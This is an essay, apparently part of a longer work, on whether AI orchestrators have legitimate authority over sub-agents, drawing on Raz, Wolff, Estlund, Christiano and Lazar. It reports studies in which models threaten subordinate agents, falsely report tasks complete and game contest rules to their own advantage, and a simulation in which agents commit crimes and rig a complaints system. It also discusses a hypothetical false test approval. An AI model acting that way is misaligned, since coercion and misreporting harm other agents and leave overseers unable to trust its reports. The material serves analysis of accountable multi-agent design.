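In *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) formalises consent for decisions that affect several parties. The principle is that nobody should be bound by a commitment they did not authorise, with each party's standing weighted by its stake. A decision is authorised when Σsᵢcᵢ ≥ θΣsᵢ, where sᵢ is party i's stake, cᵢ is 1 if it consents and 0 if it does not, and θ is the share required. Suppose the customer company has a stake of 6 in the access decision, the vendor 1 and the other customers 3. If only the company and the vendor agree, they hold 70 per cent of the stakes. That satisfies a two-thirds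 rule but not the full principle, which requires unanimity (θ = 1). Farzulla warns that an absence of conflict does not prove consent, since people may have no way out or may stand to lose too much by objecting. Farzulla also proposed a "friction" score that combines stakes, lack of information and how well the parties' aims align, but in simulations with learning agents it predicted coordination losses less well than a model that treated these factors separately. The authorisation formula is more useful, but somebody still has to decide who is affected and how to measure their stakes. Because the formula records consent only as yes or no, it also treats a reluctant yes the same as a willing one.

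### Beings designed to want to serve

Philosophers have debated a more extreme version of trained readiness, in which designers create artificial people who want nothing more than to serve. Petersen defends the practice in *Designing People to Serve* (2011). Petersen imagines a machine that can build a person, in the full moral sense, with any hardwired desires, including one who enjoys folding clean laundry as much as humans enjoy a fine meal.

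To show that such a person could be free, Petersen supposes that natural selection gives humans a much stronger desire to make art. These humans would be no less free than people are now. If the machine then made a molecular duplicate of one of them, it would be odd if the duplicate were less free just because somebody had designed it. Petersen argues that a love of laundry differs from a love of art only in its content, so it leaves a person equally free. People designed to love laundry could still reflect on their desires and reject them, much as Gandhi could reason himself out of acting on hunger. If they did, Petersen thinks it would be wrong to make them keep doing the laundry.

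Petersen also questions whether the design would harm anyone. If the maker had created a sculptor instead, a different person would have existed, so the laundry worker can't complain of having lost a better life.

Bartek Chomanski grants that the servants might be autonomous on some accounts of autonomy, and that creating them might do more good than harm. He objects that their designers show the vice of manipulativeness, because they decide what another rational being will do with its life and leave it almost no realistic alternative (summarised in Schwitzgebel 2025, *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*). This criticism of the designers' attitude could be correct even if the servants' agreement were valid, just as a salesman can be manipulative towards a customer who would have bought the car anyway. It therefore gives a reason not to make such servants,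 but does not by itself show that their consent fails to bind them.

*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) raises a more direct problem for consent. It considers AIs that are about as cognitively sophisticated as humans, have moral status, and have no desires unrelated to their service. They are happy, nobody coerces them, and they never do anything immoral. Bales argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy. One reason is that a servant that vacuums only because a human wants a clean room takes all its aims from someone else, which Bales thinks shows a lack of self-respect. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who chooses her clothes, her guests and everything else to suit her husband.

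The other reason concerns how the servants came to want it. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hypnotises Beth, an easy-going academic, to make her as industrious as her colleague Ann. Beth's mind now resembles Ann's in the relevant respects, but only Ann's autonomy seems intact. If external causes always undermined autonomy, no human would have any. Mele thinks they undermine it when they instil desires that a person is practically unable to shed. Bales prefers to say that they undermine it when they reflect a lack of respect for the person's agency, as when someone creates a being purely to satisfy their own wishes.

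Petersen and Bales therefore disagree about whether two people in the same present state can differ in freedom because of their histories. A consent theorist has reason to side with Bales, because history already matters to consent. Two people may sign identical contracts, yet only one is bound if the other signed because someone threatened their family. Petersen can reply that threats and hypnosis override desires a person already has, while the laundry worker never wanted anything else. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that the worker had a choice, because the designer fixed its desires before it existed.

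Bales also rejects the argument that creating willing servants is acceptable because nobody is harmed. If a husband secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier, he may wrong her without leaving her worse off. A couple who had a child in order to sell it into slavery would also act wrongly, even if the child preferred that life to never existing. Bales concludes that there are strong reasons against creating willing servants, though other considerations might outweigh them.

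Bales allows that an AI might serve humans to some extent and still be autonomous if it also had many desires that it could shed or had developed for itself. Schwitzgebel argues that AI persons should also have a long period in which to explore their values, and perhaps rebel, before they commit to a job. A human dishwasher, similarly, may have chosen the work after a childhood spent exploring, and sometimes rejecting, the values of parents and society. A sub-agent that exists for one task gets no such period, although the developer could in principle give one to the underlying model.

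All of these writers assume that the servants have moral status. If they have none, their designers cannot impair their autonomy, leave them without self-respect or manipulate them. A firm could then make an agent eager to take orders without wronging it, and the remaining moral questions would concern the people affected.

### Why trained acceptance cannot justify the training

Suppose a developer trains a model to take direction from orchestrators, asks it whether it accepts their authority, and then cites its yes as the justification for the training. This is circular, because the model's answer is a product of the training and so cannot be independent permission for it. The same model would have said no if the developer had trained it to reject orchestrators, and it would have accepted a rival company's authority if it had been trained to obey that company.

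Timing makes the problem worse, because permission normally has to come before the act it permits, and the model that gives the answer did not exist in that form until training had finished. Even if Beth said after her hypnosis that she was delighted with her new work ethic, that would hardly have entitled the dean to hypnotise her. Hume made a similar point about kings. He wrote that people willingly consent to a prince because they already think him their lawful ruler, so their consent does not give him his title. A model trained to treat an orchestrator's messages as authoritative is likewise responding to an authority it takes to exist already.

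Whether or not the model has moral status, its acceptance is poor evidence that the arrangement is justified, because it would have accepted an unjustified one too.

Parents also raise children to accept certain rules, and adults are often grateful for it. But children usually meet other influences and can grow up to reject what they were taught. Parents can also defend a rule without relying on the child's later approval, for instance by showing that it kept the child safe. Similarly, a developer may have good reasons to train agents to accept some orders, such as preventing accidents or keeping people in control, but those reasons have to justify the training without relying on the agents' acceptance. A model's acceptance could add support if the developer had not trained for it. For example, it would count for more if a model trained only for accuracy and honesty accepted some orchestrators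 and refused others, for reasons that held up when people checked them.

### When refusing would be wrong

If consent is always necessary, people can escape authority by refusing it for bad reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone might refuse to obey a perfectly just state out of spite, or to enjoy its benefits without sharing the burdens. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund addresses this problem with an idea he calls normative consent. In his example, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant tells an able-bodied passenger to follow instructions for helping the injured. The passenger refuses. Estlund argues that a refusal can be void because it is wrong, just as consent can be void because it was coerced. On this view, the passenger is wrong to refuse, so he is under the attendant's authority as if he had agreed.

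Suppose, during the migration, the vendor's system begins sending customers' private records to strangers. The customer company's orchestrator has found the fault and asks the vendor's agent to follow its directions for five minutes while they stop the leak. If there is no better way to stop it and the directions are safe, it would be wrong for the vendor to refuse. On Estlund's account, the vendor is then bound as though it had consented. This avoids the problem of trained acceptance, because the vendor is bound whether or not its agent was disposed to say yes.

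But it's hard to see what consent contributes. The refusal is wrong because people urgently need the leak to stop, and that need seems to justify following the orchestrator's directions without any appeal to consent. Hume objected similarly to basing political duty on promises. People should keep promises and obey governments for the same reason, that society needs them to, so "we gain nothing by resolving the one into the other". Having a duty to agree is also different from having agreed, just as a man who ought to sell his spare ticket to a friend hasn't sold it merely because he ought to.

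Estlund's defenders can point out that a duty to accept direction differs from a duty to do each thing ordered. Nobody on the plane had a duty to fetch the blue bag until the attendant asked for it. This distinction explains why the passenger needs a director, but the need for coordination can explain that equally well, without the fiction that the passenger agreed.

Consent still matters when refusing it is not wrong. The vendor may decline to let the orchestrator manage its servers for a month, even if the orchestrator would manage them better. Under normative consent that refusal stands, because the vendor is entitled to run its own business even if it does so badly.

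## The service view: authority must help the directed agent do what it already has reason to do

On the service view, an orchestrator has authority only where following its orders would help the agents it directs do what they already had reason to do. Orders that make their work worse do not bind them, even if the orchestrator has its principal's full backing and the sub-agents agreed to take its direction.

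The service view comes from Joseph Raz, who asks in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) how anyone could be justified in subjecting their own will to another person's. His answer is that the other person may be providing a service. Suppose a walker wants to cross a bog safely and meets a guide who knows where the ground is firm. She had her aim before she met him, and she is more likely to achieve it by doing as he says.

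### Raz's three theses

Raz's central claim is the *normal justification thesis*. It says that the usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to them if they treated the first person's orders as binding than if they relied on their own judgment of those reasons. The orders themselves do not count among the reasons, since otherwise any order could justify itself.

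According to the *dependence thesis*, an authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The guide should pick a route for the walker's safety, not because it passes his cousin's café. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of taxation. People already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, and a good tax system tells them how much to pay and to whom. An authority may also consider other reasons, such as the needs of its own bureaucracy, as long as it acts mainly on reasons that apply to its subjects.

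The *pre-emption thesis* is that an order gives a pre-emptive reason, one that replaces the reasons the order rests on. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina after considering the fun and the risks. A member who breaks the rule because the toys are fun is reopening a question the board has decided. Raz compares this to bringing a case back to court after the judge has ruled.

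The third thesis depends on the other two. As with the speed limit, it makes sense for people to set their own reasons aside only if the order reflects those reasons more reliably than their own judgment would.

### Wolff's objection

Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, denies that anyone can have this kind of authority over a responsible adult. He argues that everyone with free will and reason has a duty to take responsibility for their actions, which means trying to find out what they ought to do and making the final decision. They may learn from others, but only as a mathematician learns from colleagues, by following the argument and seeing that it is valid, not by taking moral instruction on trust. Obeying means doing what someone says because they say it, so a person who obeys gives up the final decision. Wolff concludes that no state has legitimate authority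 over people who take this duty seriously.

Wolff concedes that it can be reasonable to give up some autonomy, as a patient does when she places herself in a doctor's hands. He even wonders whether, in a world full of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to.

Raz's reply starts from similar cases, in which people know that their judgement is limited and open to bias, and that they sometimes lack the resolve to act on it. If a patient would choose the wrong drug more often than her doctor would, she acts worse by her own standards when she insists on choosing for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to develop this reply. In the first, the patient thinks about her limits, decides to follow the doctor on medication, and so exercises her autonomy at a higher level. The second rejects the duty of autonomy. On this view, a patient can act well by following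 good orders even if only the doctor understands the reasons for them, because the doctor reliably guides her to do what those reasons support.

The second version fits a sub-agent better, since its developer usually decides in advance whose orders it will follow. But if the sub-agent does not judge for itself whether to trust the orchestrator, the developer has to make sure that the orders reflect the right reasons.

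Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, notes that Raz accepts the moral importance Wolff gives to autonomy and tries to reconcile it with authority. Gur argues that some tension would remain even if Raz succeeded, because one part of a person's autonomy gives way to another. For example, a patient who defers to a doctor still chooses the doctor but no longer chooses the drug. Gur also quotes the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who thought the most far-reaching effect of submitting to authority is that people stop feeling responsible.

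Wolff says that they remain responsible, while Owens, in *What is the problem with authority*, argues that obeying a binding command transfers responsibility for compliance to the superior. That requires a superior who can bear the responsibility. An orchestrator cannot, so responsibility for skipping the backup in the database migration would have to pass to the manager, who may never hear of the order.

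### Matters better decided for oneself

Raz later placed more weight on a further requirement, the *independence condition*. Following someone else may lead to better choices, but on some matters it is more important that people choose for themselves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a team of government psychologists could direct Alf to better friendships than he would form alone, but it would still be better for him to choose his own friends.

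A sub-agent has no friends to choose and may have no life of its own, but its independent judgement can still be useful because it can catch mistakes the orchestrator misses. Suppose the orchestrator wrongly passes 10 per cent of faulty software versions, and the testing agent, working alone, wrongly passes 20 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, only 2 per cent of faulty versions get past both. If the testing agent instead adopts the orchestrator's verdict because the orchestrator is more accurate, 10 per cent get through.

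Raz was concerned with people's control over their own lives, so this example probably belongs under the normal justification thesis. The testing agent has reason to provide a separate check, and deferring to the orchestrator would not help it do that. Either way, an orchestrator that is better at spotting faults has no authority over the testing agent's verdict, though it may have authority over which tests to run first.

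### Which reasons already apply to a sub-agent

A sub-agent's reasons most obviously come from its mandate, meaning what its principal wants it to do. The coding agent has reason to move the customer records by midnight because the manager asked for that. It doesn't need a view about every detail. Placani's yacht-club member may not care about inflatable toys, but she wants the club to run well, which gives her a reason to follow the board's rules. Similarly, the coding agent may have no reason to copy one file before another, except that the job goes better if it follows the orchestrator's plan.

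If only the mandate counts, the orchestrator serves the coding agent by serving the manager, which brings the service view close to the delegation view. But on the delegation view, an orchestrator that the manager put in charge keeps its authority even when it gives poor orders within its scope, whereas on the service view it loses authority over whatever it handles worse than the coding agent would. The service view might also give an orchestrator from another company some authority over the coding agent because it knows more about databases, though critics object that expertise gives nobody a right to command.

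The directed agent's reasons must come from moral duties to third parties as well as from its mandate, whether those duties belong to the agent or to the people who deploy it. Suppose a fraudster sets an agent to write emails that trick people into revealing their passwords, and an orchestrator's directions make the emails far more effective. The agent fulfils its mandate better by following those directions, but that does not make the orchestrator's authority legitimate.

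The verdict on the backup changes when we count the coding agent's reasons beyond the deadline. Skipping the backup, as the orchestrator orders, helps the agent meet the deadline. But the agent also has reason to protect the customers whose records it is moving, and to protect the company from losing those records, and following the order makes it worse at both. The vendor's agent has different reasons, which come from the vendor's instructions, promises, and duties to other customers. The orchestrator wants administrator access because its own company is in a hurry. That wasn't already a reason for the vendor's agent to grant access, but it would have been if the vendor had promised customers prompt access to their own databases.

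Even with moral reasons included, the normal justification thesis can give odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case that Thomas Christiano adapted from Bernard Williams. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he would run it worse than any other candidate and so slow production. He serves his own reasons best by taking the job and doing as the Nazis direct, so the thesis seems to imply that they have authority over him.

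Raz can reply that George may have a duty to follow the orders without the Nazis having any *right* to rule him. That reply still grants the Nazis some authority, which many readers will find perverse. Nathan Adams would add to the theory that an authority must be trustworthy and must accept the responsibility that comes with changing what other people have reason to do. The Nazis meet neither condition. Their orders also violate the dependence thesis, because they rest on the Nazis' aims and not on George's.

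**A sub-agent's own interests**, if it had any, would also count among its reasons. If it could suffer, the orchestrator would have to take that into account before ordering it to keep retrying a hopeless task for ten hours. Its preferences would matter less. Raz thinks authority rests on categorical reasons, which apply to people whatever they want, so a sub-agent's preference for writing new code over copying files would not weaken the orchestrator's authority to decide who copies them. If sub-agents have no interests, their mandates and their duties to other people are the only reasons left to consider.

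### Authority over some decisions and not others

Suppose a sub-agent faces 1,000 decisions, of which 200 concern security. Working alone, it gets 80 per cent of them right. If it always follows the orchestrator, it gets 90 per cent right. But its results differ by subject.

| | Security (200 decisions) | Everything else (800 decisions) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent decides alone | 190 right (95%) | 610 right (76.25%) | 800 right (80%) |
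| It always follows the orchestrator | 140 right (70%) | 760 right (95%) | 900 right (90%) |
| It follows the orchestrator except on security | 190 right (95%) | 760 right (95%) | 950 right (95%) |

On the service view, the orchestrator has authority over all the sub-agent's work except security. The totals favor obeying it, but on security the sub-agent would make 50 fewer correct decisions by doing so. Raz reaches a similar conclusion about governments. Most claim authority over all their citizens on any subject they choose to regulate, and he doubts that any government has that much.

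Authority can also vary between subjects. A second sub-agent might get only 60 per cent of security decisions right on its own, but 70 per cent by following the orchestrator. The same security order would then bind the second sub-agent but not the first.

If dividing decisions into two groups helps, dividing them further might help more. At the extreme, the sub-agent would follow only the correct orders and get everything right, but it would then be relying on its own judgement about every order. The sub-agent must be able to tell which group a decision belongs to without first working out the right answer. Security is a reasonable candidate, because an agent can usually tell that a task involves passwords or access rights. It doesn't have to recognise every case. If it noticed only 160 of the 200 security decisions and followed the orchestrator on the other 40, with the usual 70 per cent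 success, it would still get 940 decisions right.

### When agents must act on one plan

These figures treat each decision as separate, but agents in a group often need to make the same choice. Suppose four coding agents each convert a quarter of the customer records, and each must choose whether to write 3 April 2026 as 03/04/2026 or 04/03/2026. If each tosses a coin, all four will match only one time in eight. If the orchestrator tells them all to put the year first, and they obey, they will match every time.

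To coordinate its sub-agents, the orchestrator doesn't need better judgement than they have. This matters in a system like OpenAI's, where the agent at the top runs on the same model as its sub-agents. Raz thinks that the ability to secure coordination is a major factor in the legitimacy of political authorities, perhaps the main one. The need for coordination also explains why an order can bind an agent that has a better idea. A coding agent that prefers another format would make the database worse if it were the only one to use that format. Even a sub-agent that is excellent at security should not choose its own encryption method if the other agents then can't read its files.

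Wolff answers this with the example of a sinking ship, where passengers may do well to follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats because everyone else is following them and people would die in the confusion otherwise. He says that a passenger who complies for this reason is not recognising the captain's authority, since she would do the same if another passenger had started shouting orders and people had obeyed. *Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* (2019) also argues that the need to solve coordination problems does not imply a need for legitimate authority in Raz's sense. The coding agents could have settled the date format by reading a shared style guide.

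A defender of Raz can accept that the other passenger would also have authority over the lifeboats, for as long as people followed that passenger's directions. On this view, authority comes from the service, and the captain's uniform matters only because people are likely to follow someone who wears it. A style guide works well for problems that somebody foresaw, but when a new one arises, an agent has to notice that the others need a common answer, choose one and tell them. Raz thinks authorities are often better placed than their subjects to judge when coordination is worthwhile.

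But this does not show that the order pre-empts other reasons. The value of acting together could be an ordinary reason that each agent weighs against others, a criticism Raz has made of rival theories that ground authority in the good achieved by collective effort. The order pre-empts other reasons only if agents who keep reconsidering the plan will spoil it more often than they improve it. That is plausible for date formats, but less so when agents can quickly send objections to the orchestrator and get back a revised plan.

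Coordination can also extend authority to agents that never agreed to it. Suppose the scheduling agent for a loading bay gives ten lorries half-hour slots from 8 a.m. and offers an eleventh firm the 1 p.m. slot. That firm's agent could send its lorry at 8 and push in. If the agent's only reason is its firm's wish for an early delivery, it does better by ignoring the schedule, and the scheduling agent has no authority over it. If it also has reason not to make ten other lorries half an hour late, it may do better by waiting. On the service view, the firm could then have a duty to follow a schedule it had no part in making.

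### Do orders have to exclude other reasons?

Some philosophers think it is irrational to ignore the facts of a particular case just because an authority has already decided. If following an order will plainly do harm, an agent should notice. But if the agent checks each order for harm, it seems to be doing the reasoning that pre-emption was meant to rule out.

Raz answers that people can look out for clear exceptions and ignore the rest. If the orchestrator tells a coding agent to copy 50,000 records into a table with room for 500, the mistake is obvious. But the agent would have to work through the whole plan again to discover that copying the records in a different order would save three minutes. It can act on obvious mistakes without searching for ones that are harder to find.

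Gur proposes an alternative in the book *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons*. According to *Review of Noam Gur, Legal Directives and Practical Reasons*, a reasonably just legal system that respects the rule of law gives its subjects a reason to adopt a law-abiding attitude, which includes a disposition to comply that other reasons can override. Someone with this attitude complies less often than someone who treats laws as pre-emptive, but more often than someone who weighs every case afresh. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports that Gur considers the problem "partly motivational". People make exceptions for themselves when the law is inconvenient, and a stable habit of compliance helps them resist doing so.

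Psarras (2025), in *Pre-emptive reasons, dispositions, and the authority of law*, stresses that Gur's model is incompatible with pre-emption. The two differ when a reason that pre-emption would exclude turns out to be very strong. Suppose the orchestrator orders a coding agent to copy the files in alphabetical order, and the agent works out that this will take two hours longer. If the order pre-empts reasons of efficiency, it pre-empts even large ones, unless the mistake is clear enough to count as an exception. Under Gur's model, the delay could be weighty enough to override the habit of obeying.

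Whether an overridable habit gives better results depends on when the sub-agent overrides it. If each of the 800 decisions outside security has one right option and one wrong one, and the two agents' errors are independent, the sub-agent and the orchestrator will disagree in about 211 cases. The orchestrator will be right in about 180 of them and the sub-agent in about 30. If the sub-agent overrides the orchestrator in a random half of their disagreements, its correct decisions fall from 760 to 685. But if it overrides only 20 times, on good evidence, and is right in 15 of them, the total rises to 770. Gur's model therefore works better if the sub-agent can tell when its own judgement is unusually good, while Raz's works better if it merely feels confident. If asking takes only a few seconds, the sub-agent can often avoid the choice by reporting the delay and letting the orchestrator reconsider.

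Pre-emption might also be defended on other grounds. Vassiliou (2022), in *The Normativity of Law*, argues that Gur's criticism works only if one accepts the normal justification and dependence theses. For example, someone who thinks that orders exclude reasons because they come from a fair procedure need not show that obedience gives more accurate results.

### Weighing an AI system's judgement

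*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) raises the parallel question of whether people who consult a highly reliable AI system should replace their own reasons for belief with its answer. The case for doing so rests on the system's track record. If it is right more often than they are, mixing their own views with its answer will tend to make them less accurate, as the 685 correct decisions in the example above illustrate.

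Lange thinks the usual objections to this kind of deference are even stronger for AI systems than for human experts. An opaque system with an excellent record may look infallible, so users assume it has already accounted for everything they know. It also shows fewer signs of doubt or incoherence that might warn them of a mistake. A doctor who adopts a system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan it used has no basis of her own to fall back on if the diagnosis is wrong.

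Lange would therefore have users treat an AI system's answer as one reason among others, though a weighty one. They should defer to it by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference when the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, when there are signs of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when they know of evidence that the system probably did not consider.

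This applies most directly to an orchestrator's reports, such as a claim that an afternoon backup exists. If the coding agent finds the backup folder empty, it has evidence that the orchestrator probably lacked, and it should not keep believing the backup exists merely because the orchestrator is usually right.

A defender of Raz can say that orders are different because an agent can follow one without believing it is the best choice. Four agents can disagree about the best date format without harming the database, as long as they all use the same format. An agent can therefore weigh the evidence freely when it forms a belief and still have good reason to act on the orchestrator's decision.

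In two of Lange's four situations, Raz would also deny that the orchestrator has authority. An order outside the area in which the orchestrator is reliable falls outside its authority, as with security in the example. Repeated errors are evidence that the orchestrator no longer meets the condition set by the normal justification thesis. Disagreement with an equally reliable source is harder, since the agent must work out which of the two serves it better. The main conflict is over new evidence. Raz could argue that an order replaces only the reasons that the orchestrator was in a position to consider, so a discovery it never heard about still counts. But a sub-agent can nearly always find some detail that the orchestrator overlooked, so this reply preserves the orchestrator's authority only if it is limited to details serious enough that they might well have changed the order.

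### Knowing that an orchestrator qualifies

Raz also holds that people can be under an authority only if they can find out, by reasonable inquiry, that it meets his conditions. Otherwise they would obey the right authorities only by luck. The more important the benefit of obeying, the more inquiry is reasonable.

A sub-agent that starts work at 10 p.m. and stops at midnight has no experience of the orchestrator's earlier orders, but its developer could keep a record of them and tell it which orders to follow. Since Raz asks for reliable beliefs, a trustworthy report would probably be enough. The developer would need a fair amount of data. With 100 decisions made alone and 100 made under direction, the gap between 80 and 90 per cent is about twice the standard error, which is roughly where chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The larger gap on security would be about as clear, even though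 each set would contain only 20 security decisions.

On Raz's account, subjects need not understand an authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its performance for themselves. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) suggests that a very large gap in ability could prevent this. A sub-agent can check whether every record reached the new database, but it may have no way to tell whether a far more capable orchestrator chose the best design for the company's needs over the next ten years.

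Placani raises several further doubts. The first relies on a distinction between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. Someone may believe that a tall ladder is stable and still refuse to climb it until she has checked, and a scientist may use a theory in her research without believing it. Placani argues that the normal justification thesis shows only that people would do well to act *as if* someone had authority, and gives them no reason to believe that the person has it. Yet Raz's knowability condition requires that belief.

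The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains a good reply, although it addresses a similar objection from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. On Raz's theory, having a duty to obey is the same as having a categorical and pre-emptive reason to do as the authority says. If the coding agent has such a reason to follow the orchestrator's plan, nothing more has to be true for the orchestrator to have authority over it. This removes the gap between acting as if the orchestrator had authority and the orchestrator actually having it, but it answers Placani only if Raz is right about what duties are.

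Placani's stronger objection is that people may be unable to tell whether the conditions hold. Raz concedes that the value of choosing well and the value of choosing for oneself may be impossible to compare, in which case nothing determines whether a person is under authority. People also disagree about what counts as a right decision, and Raz offers no full account of it. The 95 per cent figure in the worked example depends on somebody being able to grade the decisions. This is easy for a corrupted file. But if an order saves the manager $50 and makes the new database slightly harder to use, two sensible graders may disagree about whether the sub-agent was right to follow it.

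The last difficulty is that Raz seems to make incompatible demands of people. They must keep checking whether the authority improves their decisions, but they must not act on the reasons they would use to check. Placani suspects that they may not even be free to consult those reasons.

Raz's defenders can reply that pre-emption restricts which reasons an agent acts on, but leaves it free to think about all of them. A sub-agent could write down what it would have done, follow the order anyway, and send both answers to its developer. After a few hundred decisions, the developer could compare the results and narrow the orchestrator's authority where the sub-agent had been right more often. This would work for file copying and for tests that run in seconds, but not for an order to delete the only copy of the records, because the comparison would come too late to save them.

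## The procedural view: authority comes from a fair and open procedure

Raz's account makes an orchestrator's authority depend on how well its orders turn out, so somebody has to judge the results, and people often disagree about them. Procedural theorists think that when people disagree, authority must come from a way of deciding that treats everyone concerned fairly. They hold that an order is binding because of how the decision was made and who took part in it, even if one of the parties would have done better by ignoring it.

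*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) uses an example to show that good results are not enough to make authority legitimate. An excellent investor has a friend who spends on impulse and likes risky shares. The friend would be better off if the investor managed the money, but that doesn't entitle the investor to take over the friend's bank account. Good ends can sometimes justify using illegitimate power. South Africa's apartheid government, for example, had good reason to enforce its law against murder, but doing so didn't give it a right to rule.

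### Equal say and acceptable procedures

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that a society should advance its members' interests equally, and that they should be able to see that it does. He calls this public equality. People disagree about what equal treatment requires, and their judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests. If one group decides for the rest, the others have reason to suspect that it has given their interests less weight. Christiano concludes that people can see that they are treated as equals only if each has an equal say.

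The eleven haulage firms that want the same loading bay could go in order of arrival, put perishable goods first, or give priority to the largest loads. Each rule is defensible, but each favours some firms over others. If the scheduling agent belongs to a fish importer and puts perishable goods first, the other ten firms can't tell this from favouritism, even if it is the best rule. If all eleven vote on the rule, the firms that lose can see that their interests counted equally. A firm that then ignores the result is putting its own judgement above everyone else's, which Christiano regards as treating the others as inferiors. By the same reasoning, if ten firms voted to take away the eleventh's vote, their decision would have no authority over it, because they would be treating it as an inferior.

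Estlund, who also proposed the idea of normative consent, argues that nobody has authority over another person without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. "Qualified" excludes unreasonable views, so a haulier that thinks its lorries should always go first can't block a schedule just by objecting. Estlund also uses this condition to argue against rule by experts, since qualified people can disagree about who the experts are.

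A coin toss is fair because it gives each side the same chance, but few people would want a court to settle a murder trial that way. A jury hears evidence and should reach the right verdict more often than a coin would. Estlund therefore holds that laws bind when they come from a procedure that all qualified points of view could accept as tending to do better than chance. A mistaken law can still bind, because people judge the procedure by its results in general and don't reopen each decision.

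It is hard to say who is qualified. A developer that could decide this for itself might disqualify everyone who objected to its rules. Estlund requires the test of who is qualified to be acceptable to everyone it counts as qualified. A closed sect could meet that condition by counting only its own members, so he adds that the test must also be correct. People can disagree about which test is correct, too.

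Whoever chooses the procedure also has power over the outcome. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents with conflicting tasks sometimes agreed to hold a winner-take-all contest. *When AI Agents Clash*, a trade-press report on the research, describes an agent that proposed "objective" measures which favoured its own abilities. The agent later called the move "self-serving but genuinely principled". The other agents might have accepted a fair contest, but they had no reason to accept this one without checking the measures.

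### Lazar's three questions

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) asks what power is used for, how it is exercised, and who exercises it. A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple supported a phone-based contact-tracing system that protected users' privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing. They may have struck the right balance between privacy and public health, but Lazar objects that the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries rather than two companies.

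Lazar argues that power needs justifying even when it does good, because it can limit people's freedom, place some people above others, and stop a community from shaping its own affairs. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar argues that people need not abolish such power if it serves justified ends and those who use it have proper authority and follow legitimate procedures.

By Lazar's test, these questions apply to an orchestrator itself if it can substantially affect someone, could have acted otherwise, and is outside anyone else's effective control. If it is only the manager's tool, they apply to the manager. An orchestrator that sends hundreds of messages while its manager sleeps could meet the test. In the database migration, the purpose is acceptable and the manager's choice of orchestrator partly settles who may direct the work, but how the orchestrator uses its position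 remains open.

Two AI managers could get the same work done in very different ways, and the result may not show the difference. A correctly copied file doesn't show whether a manager threatened the agent that copied it. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* reports that all the models in its tests from developers other than Anthropic went on to threaten the subordinate agent. Grok and Gemini also falsely reported that the task was complete. Anthropic's models did neither.

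### Due process for the order to the testing agent

Lazar takes the standards for how power is used from the rule of law. Those who govern should be consistent and treat like cases alike. People should be able to learn why a decision was made and contest it before someone who can review it and dismiss officials for persistent misconduct. Lazar doesn't demand all this of every use of AI, and trivial decisions, such as which file to copy first, don't need a hearing. But an orchestrator that gives orders with serious consequences could meet a version of each standard.

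| Requirement | What an orchestrator could do | The order to approve without the last tests |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Follow written rules that everyone concerned can read before work starts | The orchestrator cites no rule that allows it |
| Like cases treated alike | Make the same decision for every job that is equally late and equally risky | The orchestrator would have to accept untested work from other agents too |
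| Reasons | Send the reason with the order | The message contains none, though the midnight deadline is an obvious one |
| A record | Log orders, reasons and replies where it can't alter them | The approval would put a false entry in the record |
| A channel for objection | Let a sub-agent object to someone else before it acts | An objection sent only to the orchestrator would go to the agent that wants the approval |
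| Review by someone else | Send disputed orders to a person, or to an agent it does not direct | The testing agent's job was to provide that review |
| Removal for misconduct | Lose its role if a reviewer finds serious or repeated abuse | Nobody can remove it for misconduct that the approval hides |

The company could fix part of the order by publishing a rule that lets an orchestrator cut tests on late jobs if the approval lists the tests left out and the manager gets a copy. An order to stop testing under that rule would have a good claim to bind the testing agent. Publishing a rule couldn't fix the false approval, because it achieves what the orchestrator wants only while the people who read it don't know about the order. If the company announced that "approved" might mean "not tested", nobody would rely on its approvals.

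Agents can adopt a rule that nothing enforces. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes agents that debated and adopted their own rules for a public goods game. Players in this game pay into a shared pot that grows and is then split equally, so each player gains by letting the others pay instead. One group required everyone to contribute at least 1 per cent of their wealth and declared that any shortfall would be deducted "automatically". The simulation had no mechanism for making the deductions, so the agents read the rule and decided for themselves whether to comply.

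A complaints channel can also fail to protect anyone. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, put Grok agents from three organisations in a simulated town where they could steal, assault one another and report crimes. When one organisation ran the central system honestly, there were no crimes. When that organisation cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The town still had rules, records, complaints and verdicts, but one of the parties controlled them all. When every organisation could check a shared record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. The researchers designed the record system they tested, though they registered their plans in advance and published their code.

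The victims kept sending complaints to the dishonest host, and none proposed removing an agent of the organisation that cheated, although the system allowed it. In the team's earlier studies, offenders later targeted the agents that had reported them, so a sub-agent that objects to an order may need protection from whoever gave it. Punishment also failed to change the offenders. In one study, the median time between an agent's punishment and its next crime was one hour of game time. An orchestrator that misuses its position should therefore lose it, because a penalty may not change what it does next.

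### Whose say counts

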